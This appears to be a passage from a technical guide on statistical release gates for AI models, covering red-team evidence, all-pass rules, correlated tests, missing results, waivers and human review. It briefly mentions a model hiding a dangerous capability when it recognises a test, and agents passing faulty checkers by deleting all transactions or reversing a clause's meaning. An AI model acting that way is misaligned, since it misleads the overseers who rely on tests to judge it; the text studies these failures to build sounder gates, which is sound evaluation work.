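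A benchmark of fixed prompts is inefficient because even a dangerous model answers most of them harmlessly. A skilled team of attackers who adapt their approach can learn more from far fewer attempts. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test finds harm in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds harm in a model whose risk is acceptable. If the test finds nothing in $n$ independent trials, it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

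$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Now suppose a benchmark draws a harmful response from an unsafe model once in 1,000 prompts, and from an acceptable model half as often. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to lower the odds by the same factor.

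A high success rate against unsafe models doesn't by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the attackers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. If they succeed equally often against both kinds of model, their failure provides no evidence either way. Kaur chose these figures to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe real attack teams.

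To use the formula, a developer has to measure $q_1$ by running the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because the developer needs a model it already knows is acceptable. The result will be too reassuring if the new model recognises the test and hides its ability while the reference model doesn't.

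The developer also has to count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests. A similar problem arises when a developer samples several responses to each prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts for Claude 2, and its 2023 model card reported harmful responses to four of the prompts. The confidence interval for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Kaur notes that nobody can calculate the rate of harmful responses from the published figures.

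## Combining several required criteria

A release usually depends on several results, and a team can combine them in three ways. It can require a weighted average of the results to reach some value. It can require the model to pass a minimum number of criteria, such as eight out of ten. Or it can require the model to pass every one.

### What an average hides

Suppose a team tests two versions of a chat assistant on four criteria and deploys any version that averages at least 90%. To keep the example simple, treat the scores as exact.

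| Criterion | Minimum | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Retains context | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| Replies on time | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| **Average** | **90%** | **94.5%** | **94.5%** |

Version B complies with 16% of harmful requests, more than three times the 5% the team allows, but it has the same average as version A. If the team gave refusals half the total weight, version B would still average 91% and pass.

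Medical trials have the same problem when they use composite endpoints, which combine outcomes such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths into one measure. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, warns that a drug can improve the composite while worsening its most important component. The regulator therefore wants researchers to examine each component as well. It considers a composite informative when the components are similarly important.

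An average is useful when the team would accept less of one thing in exchange for more of another. For example, if two versions have passed every required criterion, the team could use a weighted average to choose between a faster one and a more accurate one. Even then, agreeing on the weights can be hard. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release product changes. It notes that designing a single combined measure usually takes long research and close agreement within the company.

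### Why passing every test needs no correction

Each test has its own chance of a false pass, so a gate with ten tests might seem to need a stricter standard for each. It doesn't if the model has to pass all ten. Suppose each test passes a model that misses its criterion at most 5% of the time, and a model misses the safety criterion. The gate can deploy the model only if it passes all ten tests, including the safety test. If $j$ is the criterion the model misses and $k$ is the number of tests, then

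$$P(\text{passes all } k \text{ tests}) \le P(\text{passes test } j) \le 0.05$$

This holds regardless of how the test results are related. A model that misses two criteria needs two lucky results, so its chance of release is usually even lower. Statisticians call the rule that a model must pass every test an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) credits to a 1982 paper by Berger.

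A gate that accepts a model for passing any one of several tests needs a correction, because a bad model gets several chances to pass by luck. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a model that meets none of the criteria passes at least one test 40% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each would run at 0.5%. The FDA likewise requires a correction when any one of several results would count as success, for example if a burn treatment can either speed up healing or reduce scarring, but not when a migraine drug has to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom.

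Gates for updates often combine the two rules. Spotify's gate requires a change to improve at least one success metric without making any guardrail metric worse by more than a set margin. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the correction for false passes needs to cover only the success metrics.

Some writers apply the correction even when every criterion must hold. *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance* (2024) tests a revenue criterion and a user-experience criterion at 2.5% each to get 95% confidence in both, which is stricter than the release decision requires. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) explain in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that a team needs such a correction to claim that all of its confidence intervals contain the true values at once.

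Ensuring that the results for all criteria are correct at once can leave many more cases undecided. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) describes a system that checks passport photos against 14 criteria. For each criterion, the system lists the verdicts it can't rule out, and the list is designed to include the correct verdict 90% of the time. All 14 lists included the correct verdict for only 27% of photos. A Bonferroni correction raised this to 91%, but the system then asked for a new photo in at least 96% of cases. The system accepts a photo only if it clears all 14 criteria, so the correction wasn't needed to limit false acceptances.

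Zhang and colleagues tested the all-pass rule in a simulation of a model update with 32 groups of test items, which could stand for languages or types of customer. The update lowered the score on one group by 2.2 points, slightly more than the two points allowed, and raised it by eight points on each of the others, for an average gain of 7.7 points. With 512 items per group and a 5% error level, the all-pass rule released the update in 2.6% of 20,000 trials. A second rule, which blocked the update only if a test proved harm after correcting for the 32 comparisons, released it in 99.7%. With a single group, the second rule released the harmful update 92.7% of the time. Correcting for more comparisons makes harm harder to prove, so this rule becomes more lenient as the number of groups grows.

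The argument applies only if the team chose the model version before the test. A team that tests several checkpoints and releases any one that passes therefore still has to correct for the number of checkpoints it tested.

### What the all-pass rule costs

The all-pass rule blocks or delays many good models. If a good model has a 92% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is

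$$0.92^{10} = 0.43$$

If a model has a 92% chance of passing each of ten required tests, its chance of passing all ten depends on how its failures overlap. It is 92% if the failures always occur together and 20% if they never coincide.

The loss is larger near the threshold. Suppose each of the ten criteria has a 90% minimum and its own 200-question test, and the gate uses guarded acceptance. A model with a true score of 95% on every criterion passes each test 70% of the time but passes all ten less than 3% of the time. A model at 97% passes all ten about 83% of the time.

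A team can compensate with longer tests. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten criteria, a model needs about a 98% chance of passing each one. If its true score is 95%, each criterion needs about 420 questions, compared with 240 if there were only one criterion. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment, which reduces false blocks without relaxing the standard for a pass.

Another proposal is to loosen the individual tests, because a model that misses several criteria needs several lucky results to pass. With two independent criteria, each test could allow a false pass 22% of the time, and a model that misses both would pass only 5% of the time. But a model that easily meets one criterion and narrowly misses the other would pass about 22% of the time. In clinical trials that require success on several outcomes, the FDA refuses to loosen the error rate even from 5% to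 6% or 7%, because each outcome is critical on its own. It also advises trial designers to think carefully before requiring success on more than two outcomes. Release teams could apply this advice by making a criterion mandatory only if they would refuse to release a model that missed it.

### Counting several tests of the same property

Even with a 5% limit on false passes, most released models can be bad. If a team tests 1,000 bad candidates and ten good ones, and 5% of the bad ones pass, the team will release about 50 bad models and at most ten good ones.

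*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how reliable a gate is when a team uses several imperfect tests of one property. A candidate is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the gate releases it if it passes at least $r$ of $k$ tests. Each test passes an unacceptable candidate with probability $p$ and fails an acceptable one with probability $\eta$. In Pollanen's model, candidate $i$ gets a hidden score on test $j$:

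$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\rho}\,\theta_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Both $\theta_i$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. $\theta_i$ is the same on every test. For an unacceptable candidate, it is how hard the flaw is to detect with the whole set of tests, and for an acceptable one, how easy the quality is to detect. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the random variation on a single test. The candidate passes a test when $S_{ij}$ is above a cut-off, which Pollanen sets separately for the two kinds of candidate to match $p$ and $\eta$. The correlation $\rho$ is zero when errors on different tests are independent, and it approaches one when the same errors occur on every test.

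If the gate keeps a share $\sigma$ of the $n_+$ acceptable candidates and passes a share $q$ of the $n_-$ unacceptable ones, the reliability of a release is

$$\Pi = \frac{n_+\sigma}{n_+\sigma + n_-q}$$

Pollanen's main example has ten acceptable candidates and 1,000 unacceptable ones. Each test passes an unacceptable candidate with probability $p = 0.3$ and rejects an acceptable one with probability $\eta = 0.05$. If a candidate must pass eight independent tests to be released, on average about 6.6 of the ten acceptable candidates are released ($0.95^8$, or 66%), along with about 0.07 of the unacceptable ones ($1{,}000 \times 0.3^8$). The reliability, meaning the share of released candidates that are acceptable, is therefore 99%. When the tests are correlated, reaching the same reliability takes many more tests.

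| Correlation $\rho$ | Tests needed for 99% reliability, all required | Acceptable candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

The number rises so fast because the next test will probably miss a flaw that several correlated tests have already missed. Each additional test therefore removes few bad candidates but still rejects good ones.

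Pollanen proves that if test results are equally correlated for good and bad candidates, requiring more passes always makes a release more reliable. A team that considers only reliability will therefore require candidates to pass every test, even when a more lenient gate would meet its target. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes gives more than 99% reliability and keeps almost every good candidate, whereas requiring all 20 keeps 36%. Pollanen recommends the most lenient gate that meets the target. At a correlation of 0.1, that gate requires 19 passes out of 20 and keeps 74% of good candidates. At 0.3, even requiring all 20 gives only 86% reliability.

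#### A sweep of 500 checkpoints

In Pollanen's worked example, a team has 500 checkpoints from one training sweep and expects ten to be acceptable. It uses 12 benchmarks with the same error rates as before and assumes a correlation of 0.2. Requiring a checkpoint to pass all 12 gives a reliability of 93.7%, keeps 62% of the acceptable checkpoints, and results in 0.4 expected false releases. Allowing one failure keeps 86% of the acceptable checkpoints, but reliability drops to 79.2% and expected false releases rise to 2.3.

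Neither gate reaches 99%, so a team that releases a checkpoint anyway has accepted a lower standard and should record this. If the true correlation is 0.4, requiring all 12 passes gives 61.6% reliability and 4.3 expected false releases. This error in the assumed correlation is more harmful than allowing one failure.

#### How far to trust the calculation

Pollanen's figures come from assumed parameters, not from real release gates. The very large numbers also depend on how rare good candidates are. In the earlier example, where nine in ten of a team's models are good, the same formulas require three independent tests for 99% reliability, and only four if the tests have a correlation of 0.5. The figure of 5,182 is relevant to teams that search through many bad candidates, not to an ordinary series of releases.

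The correlation is between hidden scores within the good group or within the bad group, so to measure it, a team needs candidates it already knows to be good or bad. Teams can't take it from a public leaderboard, where benchmark scores for a mixture of models rise and fall together partly because some models are better overall.

The calculation also assumes that all the tests have the same error rates and that a single shared factor links them, but two coding benchmarks may share a weakness that a third test doesn't have.

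A team can avoid these assumptions by measuring how often the gate passes known good and bad candidates. But this could take a lot of data. If a team is choosing from 20 possible gates, there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, and the data have already shown that the gate passes at least 30% of good candidates, certifying 99% reliability could take about 221,000 known bad candidates, even if the gate passed none of them. Few teams could collect that many, so for most of them Pollanen's model is better suited to comparing possible gates than to guaranteeing a result.

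#### Separate requirements

Counting passes makes sense only when the tests are noisy measurements of the same property. Pollanen says the method is "not a licence to waive requirements that are each mandatory". If three benchmarks all measure whether an assistant cites its sources correctly, a team can require two passes out of three, because one failure may be a measurement error. If the three tests instead measure citation accuracy, protection of private data and refusal of harmful requests, the same rule would allow the team to release an assistant that leaks private data.

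A gate can use both methods by counting the tests passed within each criterion and then requiring every criterion to be met. The FDA describes a similar rule for rheumatoid arthritis, where a patient counts as responding to treatment only if they improve in two specific aspects of the disease and in at least three of five others.

### When the results are mixed

A model may pass some required criteria, fail others and get inconclusive results on the rest. If every criterion has a valid result, the deployment decision can follow this order.

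| Results on the required criteria | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least one proven failure | Block |
| No proven failure, but at least one inconclusive result | Needs-human |
| Every criterion passed | Deploy |

A proven failure is one that would block the model under guarded acceptance. In the running example, the accuracy result is inconclusive, so a person has to decide about it if the model passes every other criterion. If the model clearly fails a safety criterion, the gate blocks it.

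Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova use this order for passport photos, but request a new photo instead of human review. The main reason for this order is that no other result can make up for a failed required criterion. Sending a failed case to a reviewer would waste their time and might create pressure to trade the failure against good results elsewhere. Lonkar similarly treats limits on an agent's permissions and data access as conditions that a high task score can't offset.

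The main argument against the order is that it increases false blocks. A single bad result is enough to block deployment, so a good model has several chances to be blocked by bad luck. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) makes this point about product experiments, where shipping requires no multiple-testing correction for the guardrail metrics but aborting requires one across all metrics.

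The risk of a false block depends on how close the model is to the thresholds. On a 200-question test with a 90% minimum, a model at exactly 90% will by chance score low enough to count as a proven failure 2.7% of the time. With ten such independent criteria, the gate would block it 24% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model at 92% on all ten. A team worried about false blocks can require stronger evidence of failure. Lowering the blocking mark from 171 correct answers to 167 on each test reduces the 24% to about 3%, and the other cases go to a person. Some bad models will also go to a person instead of being blocked, but the change won't cause any to be deployed automatically, because the pass mark stays the same.

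The order of the tests can also hide problems if the gate stops at the first failure. The passport study checked this with 925 photos that each had exactly one fault among the 14 criteria. The system rejected 6.2% of them for a different reason and didn't flag the real fault. A release gate should therefore run every test and report every result, even after one test has failed. Otherwise, the engineers may repair the wrong thing or discover the next problem only when they resubmit the model.

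The same system rejected 68 of 69 photos that met all 14 criteria. The heads in these photos were too large, a fault the system didn't check for, and the researchers had left such photos out of its training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system handles ordinary photos, but it shows that a gate that blocks on any failure can reject almost everything when the inputs differ from those used to calibrate its tests.

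## What to do when a required result is missing

A team can weigh passes, failures and inconclusive results at a gate only if every required criterion has a valid result. Suppose a chat assistant passes its tests for correct answers, context and speed, but the test of harmful requests crashes. The team then has no evidence about whether the assistant refuses harmful requests. A pass requires evidence that the model meets the criterion, so a missing result can't count as a pass, whatever the reason it's missing.

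### Kinds of missing result

The reason for the gap determines what the team should do first.

| Case | Example | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | The team ran out of time before the safety tests | Run the test |
| Crashed | The company hosting the model stopped responding | Fix the fault and run the test again |
| Invalid scoring | An LLM judge returned a 7 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Score the saved answers again |
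| Partly complete | Only 190 of 200 questions have answers | Recover the other ten |
| Out of date | The team changed the prompt after the test | Test the new version |
| Not applicable | The test checks citations, but the product never cites anything | Confirm that the exemption was agreed in advance |

The gate can leave out a missing result only if the criterion doesn't apply. For example, Zeloni and colleagues only check whether documents support an answer when the question requires the system to look something up. A team should write down such exemptions before the test, so that nobody later marks a criterion "not applicable" because the system did badly on it.

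A model shouldn't earn credit for a criterion that doesn't apply to it. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) rate released agents on 40 capabilities, such as stopping runaway tasks and protecting passwords. Their method rated an agent "adequate" at controlling consequential actions even though it can't take any. They have since specified a new version that records the capability as not applicable in such cases.

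It can be hard to tell whether the model or the test failed. If a file won't open, the model may have written a bad file or the checking software may be broken. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that lets an AI agent work on a task until a separate checker accepts the result. To distinguish these cases, each task specifies in advance which files belong to the agent. If one of those files is empty or unreadable, the checker rejects the work. If the checker is broken, it reports that it couldn't judge the work.

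Under the same rule, an unreadable answer from the model being tested counts as wrong, since a customer couldn't use it either. An unreadable score from an LLM judge is a missing result. In his medical benchmark, Epstein instead excludes unreadable answers from the score. The choice made little difference, since counting them as wrong would have lowered one model's score from 82.2% to 81.0% and another's from 74.3% to 73.7%.

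### Why it is not a failure or an inconclusive result

If a gate records a missing test as a failure, engineers may spend days looking for a fault in the model. In one case from Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent never started because the harness withheld a setting it needed, but the log looked the same as that of an agent that had failed all four of its allowed attempts.

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a standard format for evaluation records that would prevent this confusion. Each finding has one of seven states: pass, fail, not applicable, unresolved, invalid evidence, incomplete evidence or evaluator error. Only the first two count towards a score, so a breakdown in the evaluation doesn't count against the agent.

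A missing result differs from an inconclusive one because it doesn't limit how bad the model is likely to be. With 184 correct answers out of 200, the confidence interval goes down to 87.4%, so the people deciding whether to release the model can consider whether 87.4% accuracy would be tolerable. Without a test, they can't rule out a true accuracy of 50%.

The remedies differ too. More questions may settle an inconclusive result, but they won't help if the harness crashes every time.

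### How software turns absence into a pass

Few teams would deliberately pass a model on a test that never ran. It usually happens because of how someone wrote the software.

If a model's worst result is missing, averaging the remaining scores raises its average. In the earlier example of four criteria, version B of the assistant complied with 16% of harmful requests and averaged 94.5%. If the refusal test had crashed and the software had averaged the other three scores, version B would have averaged 98%.

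Some programs fill in a missing result with zero. This makes a missing accuracy score look disastrous and blocks the model, but makes a missing harm rate look perfect. Zeloni and colleagues therefore never replace missing evidence with a default value. If a judge's score falls outside the scale, they correct it only when it is out by no more than 0.01, and otherwise treat it as an error.

Software may also store a missing number as "not a number", a special value for which every comparison is false. If the gate blocks a model when its accuracy is below 90%, a missing accuracy stored this way won't trigger the block.

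Release software often checks only whether any test failed, so a skipped test may not stop a release. Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their record checker to return an error when it can't tell whether a record is intact, because otherwise the next program would treat that result as success.

**Loops over the available results.** A gate may check the results one by one and deploy the model if none is a failure. It then also deploys the model when there are no results. Bhardwaj and colleagues found two versions of this error in software tests. One checks each item inside a loop, which does nothing when the list is empty. The other collects the bad items and then confirms that there are none, which looks safer but has the same flaw. Their first scanner for these errors detected only one of the two versions.

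#### Forty-seven faulty checkers

Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such errors in their own catalogue of 69 tasks, most of which had a purpose-built checker. They deliberately damaged finished work and recorded whether the checkers detected the damage. This exposed 47 defects in code that had already passed review and been released.

In one task, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The checker tested whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An agent could satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions. The instructions prohibited deleting any, but the checker didn't test for deletions.

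Another checker looked for invented legal citations. It recognised citations by the names of law reports on a reference list, then checked each one against the same list. An invented case attributed to an unlisted law report passed the check because the software never recognised it as a citation.

The paper attributes all 47 defects to checks that can pass when something is missing, but its counts don't support this. Thirty-four were false acceptances, two were rejections of good work, and 11 were rejections that the checker misreported as its own malfunction. Some of the false acceptances had nothing to do with missing content. In one, the agent kept the heading of a required contract clause but reversed the meaning of the text below it.

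The measurement itself was also missing results. The software at first recognised only one kind of checker, so it covered 34 of the 57 tasks and didn't report the rest as missing. After the researchers fixed this, 84 of the 233 damaged or altered files in the main test still had no verdict, because checkers had reported a breakdown instead of rejecting an empty or malformed file. The software dropped these cases from the count, which made the false acceptance rate look perfect.

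#### A list fixed in advance

Each of these errors becomes detectable when the gate starts from a list of what should be there. The team writes the list before the test, and the gate follows these steps:

1. Look up each required criterion by name.
2. Check that its result belongs to the exact version up for release, covers the expected number of questions and has valid scores.
3. Block the model if any valid result is a proven failure.
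4. Send the case to a person if a result is missing or inconclusive.
5. Deploy the model only if the number of passes equals the number of criteria on the list, and the list isn't empty.

The list of required results has to come from somewhere other than the results themselves. If the software builds the list from the result files it finds, a test that left no file will be missing from both the list and the results. The citation checker had this flaw because it used one list both to find citations and to judge them.

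The number of questions matters as well as the names of the criteria. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the accounts checker by listing the original transactions and requiring all of them to be present, so the checker also catches an agent that deletes only some of them.

A set of results can be complete even when inputs are missing, because an LLM judge can return a valid score without receiving all the evidence. While testing LLM judges, Zeloni and colleagues ran checks they had planned in advance and found that a software fault was limiting how many documents each judge received. They later confirmed that the judges had received every document in the runs they reported.

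### When ten answers are missing

Suppose the model in the running example answers 184 questions correctly and six incorrectly, and the other ten have no answer because the harness ran out of time. The verdict depends on how the team handles those ten.

| Treatment of the ten missing answers | Score | 95% interval | Result for a 90% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 184 of 190, or 96.8% | 93.3% to 98.5% | Pass |
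| Count them as wrong | 184 of 200, or 92.0% | 87.4% to 95.0% | Inconclusive |
| Count them as correct | 194 of 200, or 97.0% | 93.6% to 98.6% | Pass |

Leaving out the ten missing answers assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If so, it would almost certainly have got nine or ten of them right. It needs only five of them to reach the 189 correct answers out of 200 required under guarded acceptance, and the chance of getting fewer than five would be less than one in a million.

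Answers rarely go missing at random. A model is more likely to run out of time on a hard problem, exceed its memory limit on a long document or trigger a content filter on a dangerous request.

Suppose a test has 180 short tasks and 20 long ones. A model solves 171 of the short tasks and five of the long ones, and runs out of time on the other 15 long ones. Its score is 176 out of 200, or 88%, which misses the requirement. If the harness drops the 15 timeouts, the score becomes 176 out of 185, or 95.1%, with an interval from 91.0% to 97.4%, and the model passes under guarded acceptance.

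#### Worst-case bounds

A team can avoid guessing why the answers are missing by calculating the lowest and highest scores the model could have had. If it gave $k$ correct answers and $m$ of the $n$ answers are missing, its score on the full test would have been between

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+m}{n}$$

In the running example, the score would have been between 92% and 97%. The gap equals the share of answers that are missing, so a longer test with the same share missing wouldn't narrow it. Sampling uncertainty widens the range to between 87.4% and 98.6%.

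A gate can use these bounds to deploy the model if it would pass even with every missing answer wrong, block it if it would fail even with every missing answer right, and refer all other cases to a person. With 184 correct answers and ten missing, the model would pass only if at least five of the missing answers were right, so a person has to decide unless the team can recover the missing answers.

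The most cautious way to count missing results depends on the criterion. When accuracy must be at least 90%, it is cautious to count missing answers as wrong. But when a frontier developer wants to show that a model can complete fewer than 20% of 200 break-in tasks, counting crashed attempts as failures makes the model look safer. If the model completes 28 tasks and ten other attempts crash, it passes when the crashes count as failures. If it could have completed all ten, the total would be 38, which is too close to the limit of 40 to be conclusive.

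For rare harms, a few missing answers can change the verdict. If a model gives no harmful answers to 190 requests, the interval for its harm rate goes up to just under 2%, so it would pass a 2% limit. If the answers to ten more requests are missing and all ten were harmful, the rate across all 200 would be 5%, with an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%, and the gate would block the model.

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. One model in Epstein's study returned empty replies to 67 of 284 calls, so the bounds on its overall score would have been almost 24 points apart. He left the model out because any score would have been based on a biased subset of the questions.

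Rerunning the missing questions is usually the best solution, and it takes minutes if there are only ten. The team should do this only when the cause was outside the model, such as a network failure. If the team also reran questions with unreadable answers until the answers became readable, the model would get extra attempts that customers wouldn't give it.

### How strict the completeness check should be

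Zeloni and colleagues state that in AGO, their gate for document-based systems, absent evidence can lead only to "not evaluable" or "manual review", never to "promote", their term for deploying. Their published formula is less strict. It applies these rules to each test case in order:

- If there are no measurements at all, the case is not evaluable.
- If a blocking measurement failed, the decision is block.
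- If another measurement that counts towards the decision failed, the case goes to manual review.
- Otherwise, the decision is promote.

Suppose the software confirms that the system gave an answer, but the LLM judge never runs and leaves no record. The case has one measurement and no failures, so the formula promotes it. The formula detects missing measurements only when all of them are missing.

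Other parts of AGO make this less likely. A safety rule that times out still leaves a record, and a malformed score from a judge counts as a failed measurement. The gap remains if a measurement leaves no record at all, for example because someone switched it off by mistake. A team that adopts the formula should list the required measurements for each case and treat the case as not evaluable if any are missing. This check should come after the one for blocking failures, so that a system that has leaked private data still fails even if a score is missing.

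AGO's formula for a whole run is better protected against missing results. A run goes to a person if any case isn't evaluable, and a run with no cases is not evaluable.

Missing results can also distort the comparison between versions. AGO counts only promoted cases as successes, so a case that can't be evaluated lowers the version's pass rate. This makes the comparison stricter when the new version's results are missing and more lenient when the old version's are. In the earlier example, the current version answered 185 of 200 questions correctly and the candidate answered 180, which gave a regression risk of about 43%. The stricter AGO profile would send that candidate to a person. If ten of the current version's correct answers were missing, its count would fall to 175 and the risk to about 4%, so the statistical check would let the candidate through.

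#### Refusing over an irrelevant gap

At the other extreme, Epstein's software gives no verdict while any result is missing. His benchmark requires 7,952 results, because each of 28 models answers 142 questions twice, once without help and once with the relevant clinical rule supplied. Of those results, 38 are missing, or about 0.5%.

The verdict depends on the leading model's accuracy without help, and none of those gaps affects that score. Twenty-eight come from the other test condition, where Epstein had supplied an outdated rule on rheumatic fever. The other ten are six unreadable replies, three timeouts and one call that exceeded a usage limit, and none of them belongs to the leading model. Two missing answers from Claude Fable 5 couldn't have changed which model led, because even with both correct it would have scored only 82.5%, about ten points behind.

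A gate that used worst-case bounds would therefore have returned "undecided", as Epstein did by hand. His software may also never return a verdict on these results, because he chose not to rerun the unreadable replies. Such a strict gate gives people a reason to work around it, and they may be less open about doing so than Epstein was.

There is still a good argument for stopping when a required result is missing, even one that looks irrelevant. The outdated rule that caused 28 of the gaps also produced the faulty answer key that marked one of the leading model's correct answers wrong. A sensible compromise is to require an explanation for every gap, but withhold the verdict only if the gap or its cause could change the verdict.

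When AgentStripes can't assess a required capability, it calculates the agent's level twice, once with the capability counted as failed and once with it left out. It reports the range, with the lower level as the main result. Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public agents and couldn't determine the level of 12, because the LLM judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

Naik and colleagues' overall score is less cautious, because it normally leaves out capabilities that the judges couldn't assess. In an invented example where a higher score band starts at 50 points, leaving out one such capability gives 51.25 points and counting it as zero gives 48.24. The selection of files also had a large effect on the results. When the judges assessed the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 agents got the same level, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Naik and colleagues say that the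 levels aren't intended for deployment decisions.

#### What the gate withholds

A fail-closed gate withholds something when the evidence is incomplete, so the team has to check that it withholds the right thing. *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions* (Kim, 2026) describes a fail-closed procedure for forecasting models. The model with the most accurate forecasts can be a poor choice in practice, for example if its forecasts change so often that acting on them becomes expensive. The procedure withholds certification that this problem exists unless the evidence passes a series of checks.

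In 155 of the 362 comparisons in an audit, the most accurate model appeared not to be the best one to use. The procedure certified none of them. It sets unusable data aside and sends many unclear cases for review. When it detects no problem, it labels the case "Do not claim deployment safety".

The label matters because, when evidence is missing, Kim's procedure withholds a warning rather than blocking a release. If a team deployed every model that had no certified warning, missing evidence would make deployment easier. Small studies would never produce a warning, since in Kim's tests the procedure didn't certify even known problems from 20 or fewer repetitions. The procedure also gives the same label whether the baseline is missing or shows a mismatch, so a team can't tell from it whether anyone measured the baseline.

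### Block, review, waive or reuse

A team sometimes can't get a required result before it wants to release a model. It can block the release, refer the decision to a person, grant a temporary exemption or rely on an earlier version's result.

The best reason to block a release when a required result is missing is that any other rule can reward a team for not testing. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of passing its safety test, and reviewers approve 60% of the models that reach them without a test result. The team can then raise its chance of approval from 40% to 60% by letting the test crash. Blocking also protects reviewers from pressure to approve a release on the day of the deadline. However, it means a brief network failure can hold up a harmless update, although the delay is short if the team can rerun the test.

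The argument for **needs-human** is that a person can find out why the result is missing and how much it matters. Bousetouane's format supports this view because it blocks automatically only for a proven failure or a use that the organisation has prohibited. Undecided findings never count as passes, but they don't prove that the agent is bad either. This works only if the model stays out of production until the person decides. Releasing it because nobody replied within a day would treat the missing result as a pass.

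A **waiver** lets a team release a model for a limited time without a required result. It is most useful when keeping the current version is also dangerous. Suppose the marketing assistant is leaking customer data. A repaired version passes every test except the citation test, which can't run because the LLM judge is unavailable. Releasing the repaired version under a 48-hour waiver is safer than letting the leak continue.

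The waiver should name the missing test, give the reason, describe any other evidence and be signed by someone with the authority to grant it. It should also have an expiry date, after which the software automatically withdraws the model or restricts its use. Without this automatic step, teams will tend to renew waivers until the missing test becomes normal. The result should stay recorded as "missing" so that nobody later mistakes the waiver for a pass. Waivers are much harder to justify for dangerous capabilities, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack it has already helped someone carry out.

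A developer that releases a model before publishing its promised safety report may or may not have finished the tests. If it had finished them, the results were available for its deployment decision, although outsiders can't check them. If it hadn't, the release is effectively a waiver and needs the same signature and expiry date as any other waiver. If the developer gives only a publication date for the report, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were finished before the release.

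Finally, a team can **reuse** an earlier version's result if nothing that could affect the result has changed. For example, engineers who change only the colour of a button don't need to repeat the test of harmful requests. The team can check that nothing relevant has changed by comparing digital fingerprints of the model, prompt, tools and settings with those from the earlier test.

The comparison is less reliable when another company hosts the model, because that company may update it without notice. AgentStripes therefore treats results from actual runs as expired when the hosted model changes, and all results as expired when the developer releases a new version of the agent. Even without a change, a result more than 12 months old needs a new assessment before anyone relies on it.

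If something relevant has changed, the old result can help a person decide but shouldn't count as a pass. Even a strong earlier score provides little assurance if a new prompt might have weakened the model's refusals. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed more limited reuse between rounds of full testing, but only for a model far enough below the danger threshold that it could improve without reaching it.

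## What a human reviewer should decide

A gate sends a model to a human reviewer when a required result is inconclusive or missing. This helps only if the reviewer can do something the gate's rule can't. If reviewers approve whatever reaches them, sending models to them makes the gate weaker.

In the running example, guarded acceptance deploys a model with 189 or more correct answers and refers one with between 172 and 188 to a human reviewer. If the reviewer approves every case, the pass mark is effectively 172, eight below the 180 needed under simple acceptance. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would then reach customers about 84% of the time, compared with 23% under simple acceptance. If the reviewer approves more than about 27% of that model's inconclusive results, simple acceptance with no review would protect customers from it better.

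### What review can add

A reviewer can't narrow the confidence interval of 87.4% to 95.0% by reading the 184 correct answers and the 16 wrong ones more carefully. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) makes a similar point about companies' internal reviews of IT projects. If the evidence doesn't contain a fact that the policy requires, a reviewer can't recover it by giving a plausible answer.

People also shouldn't spend time applying rules that software could apply. Canale had three language models review 300 invented projects for matters such as security, contracts and cost. The best model met the standard in 95% of individual reviews, but it passed every review for only 77% of projects. An ordinary program with the same written rules and structured facts passed all 1,700 reviews. That is unsurprising, since the task was to follow those rules, but it shows that this part of a review needs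 no judgment, so a release team should put it in the gate.

A reviewer can contribute evidence that the gate doesn't include, such as complaints about the previous version. They may also know something about how the model will be used that the test designers overlooked. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent that screens new customers missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. Simulated tests exposed a faulty setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A reviewer who knew the bank's customers could have asked for a test of such names at the start.

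Finally, a reviewer can change what the team releases and who gets it.

### The available decisions

| Decision | Example | What the reviewer writes down |
|---|---|---|
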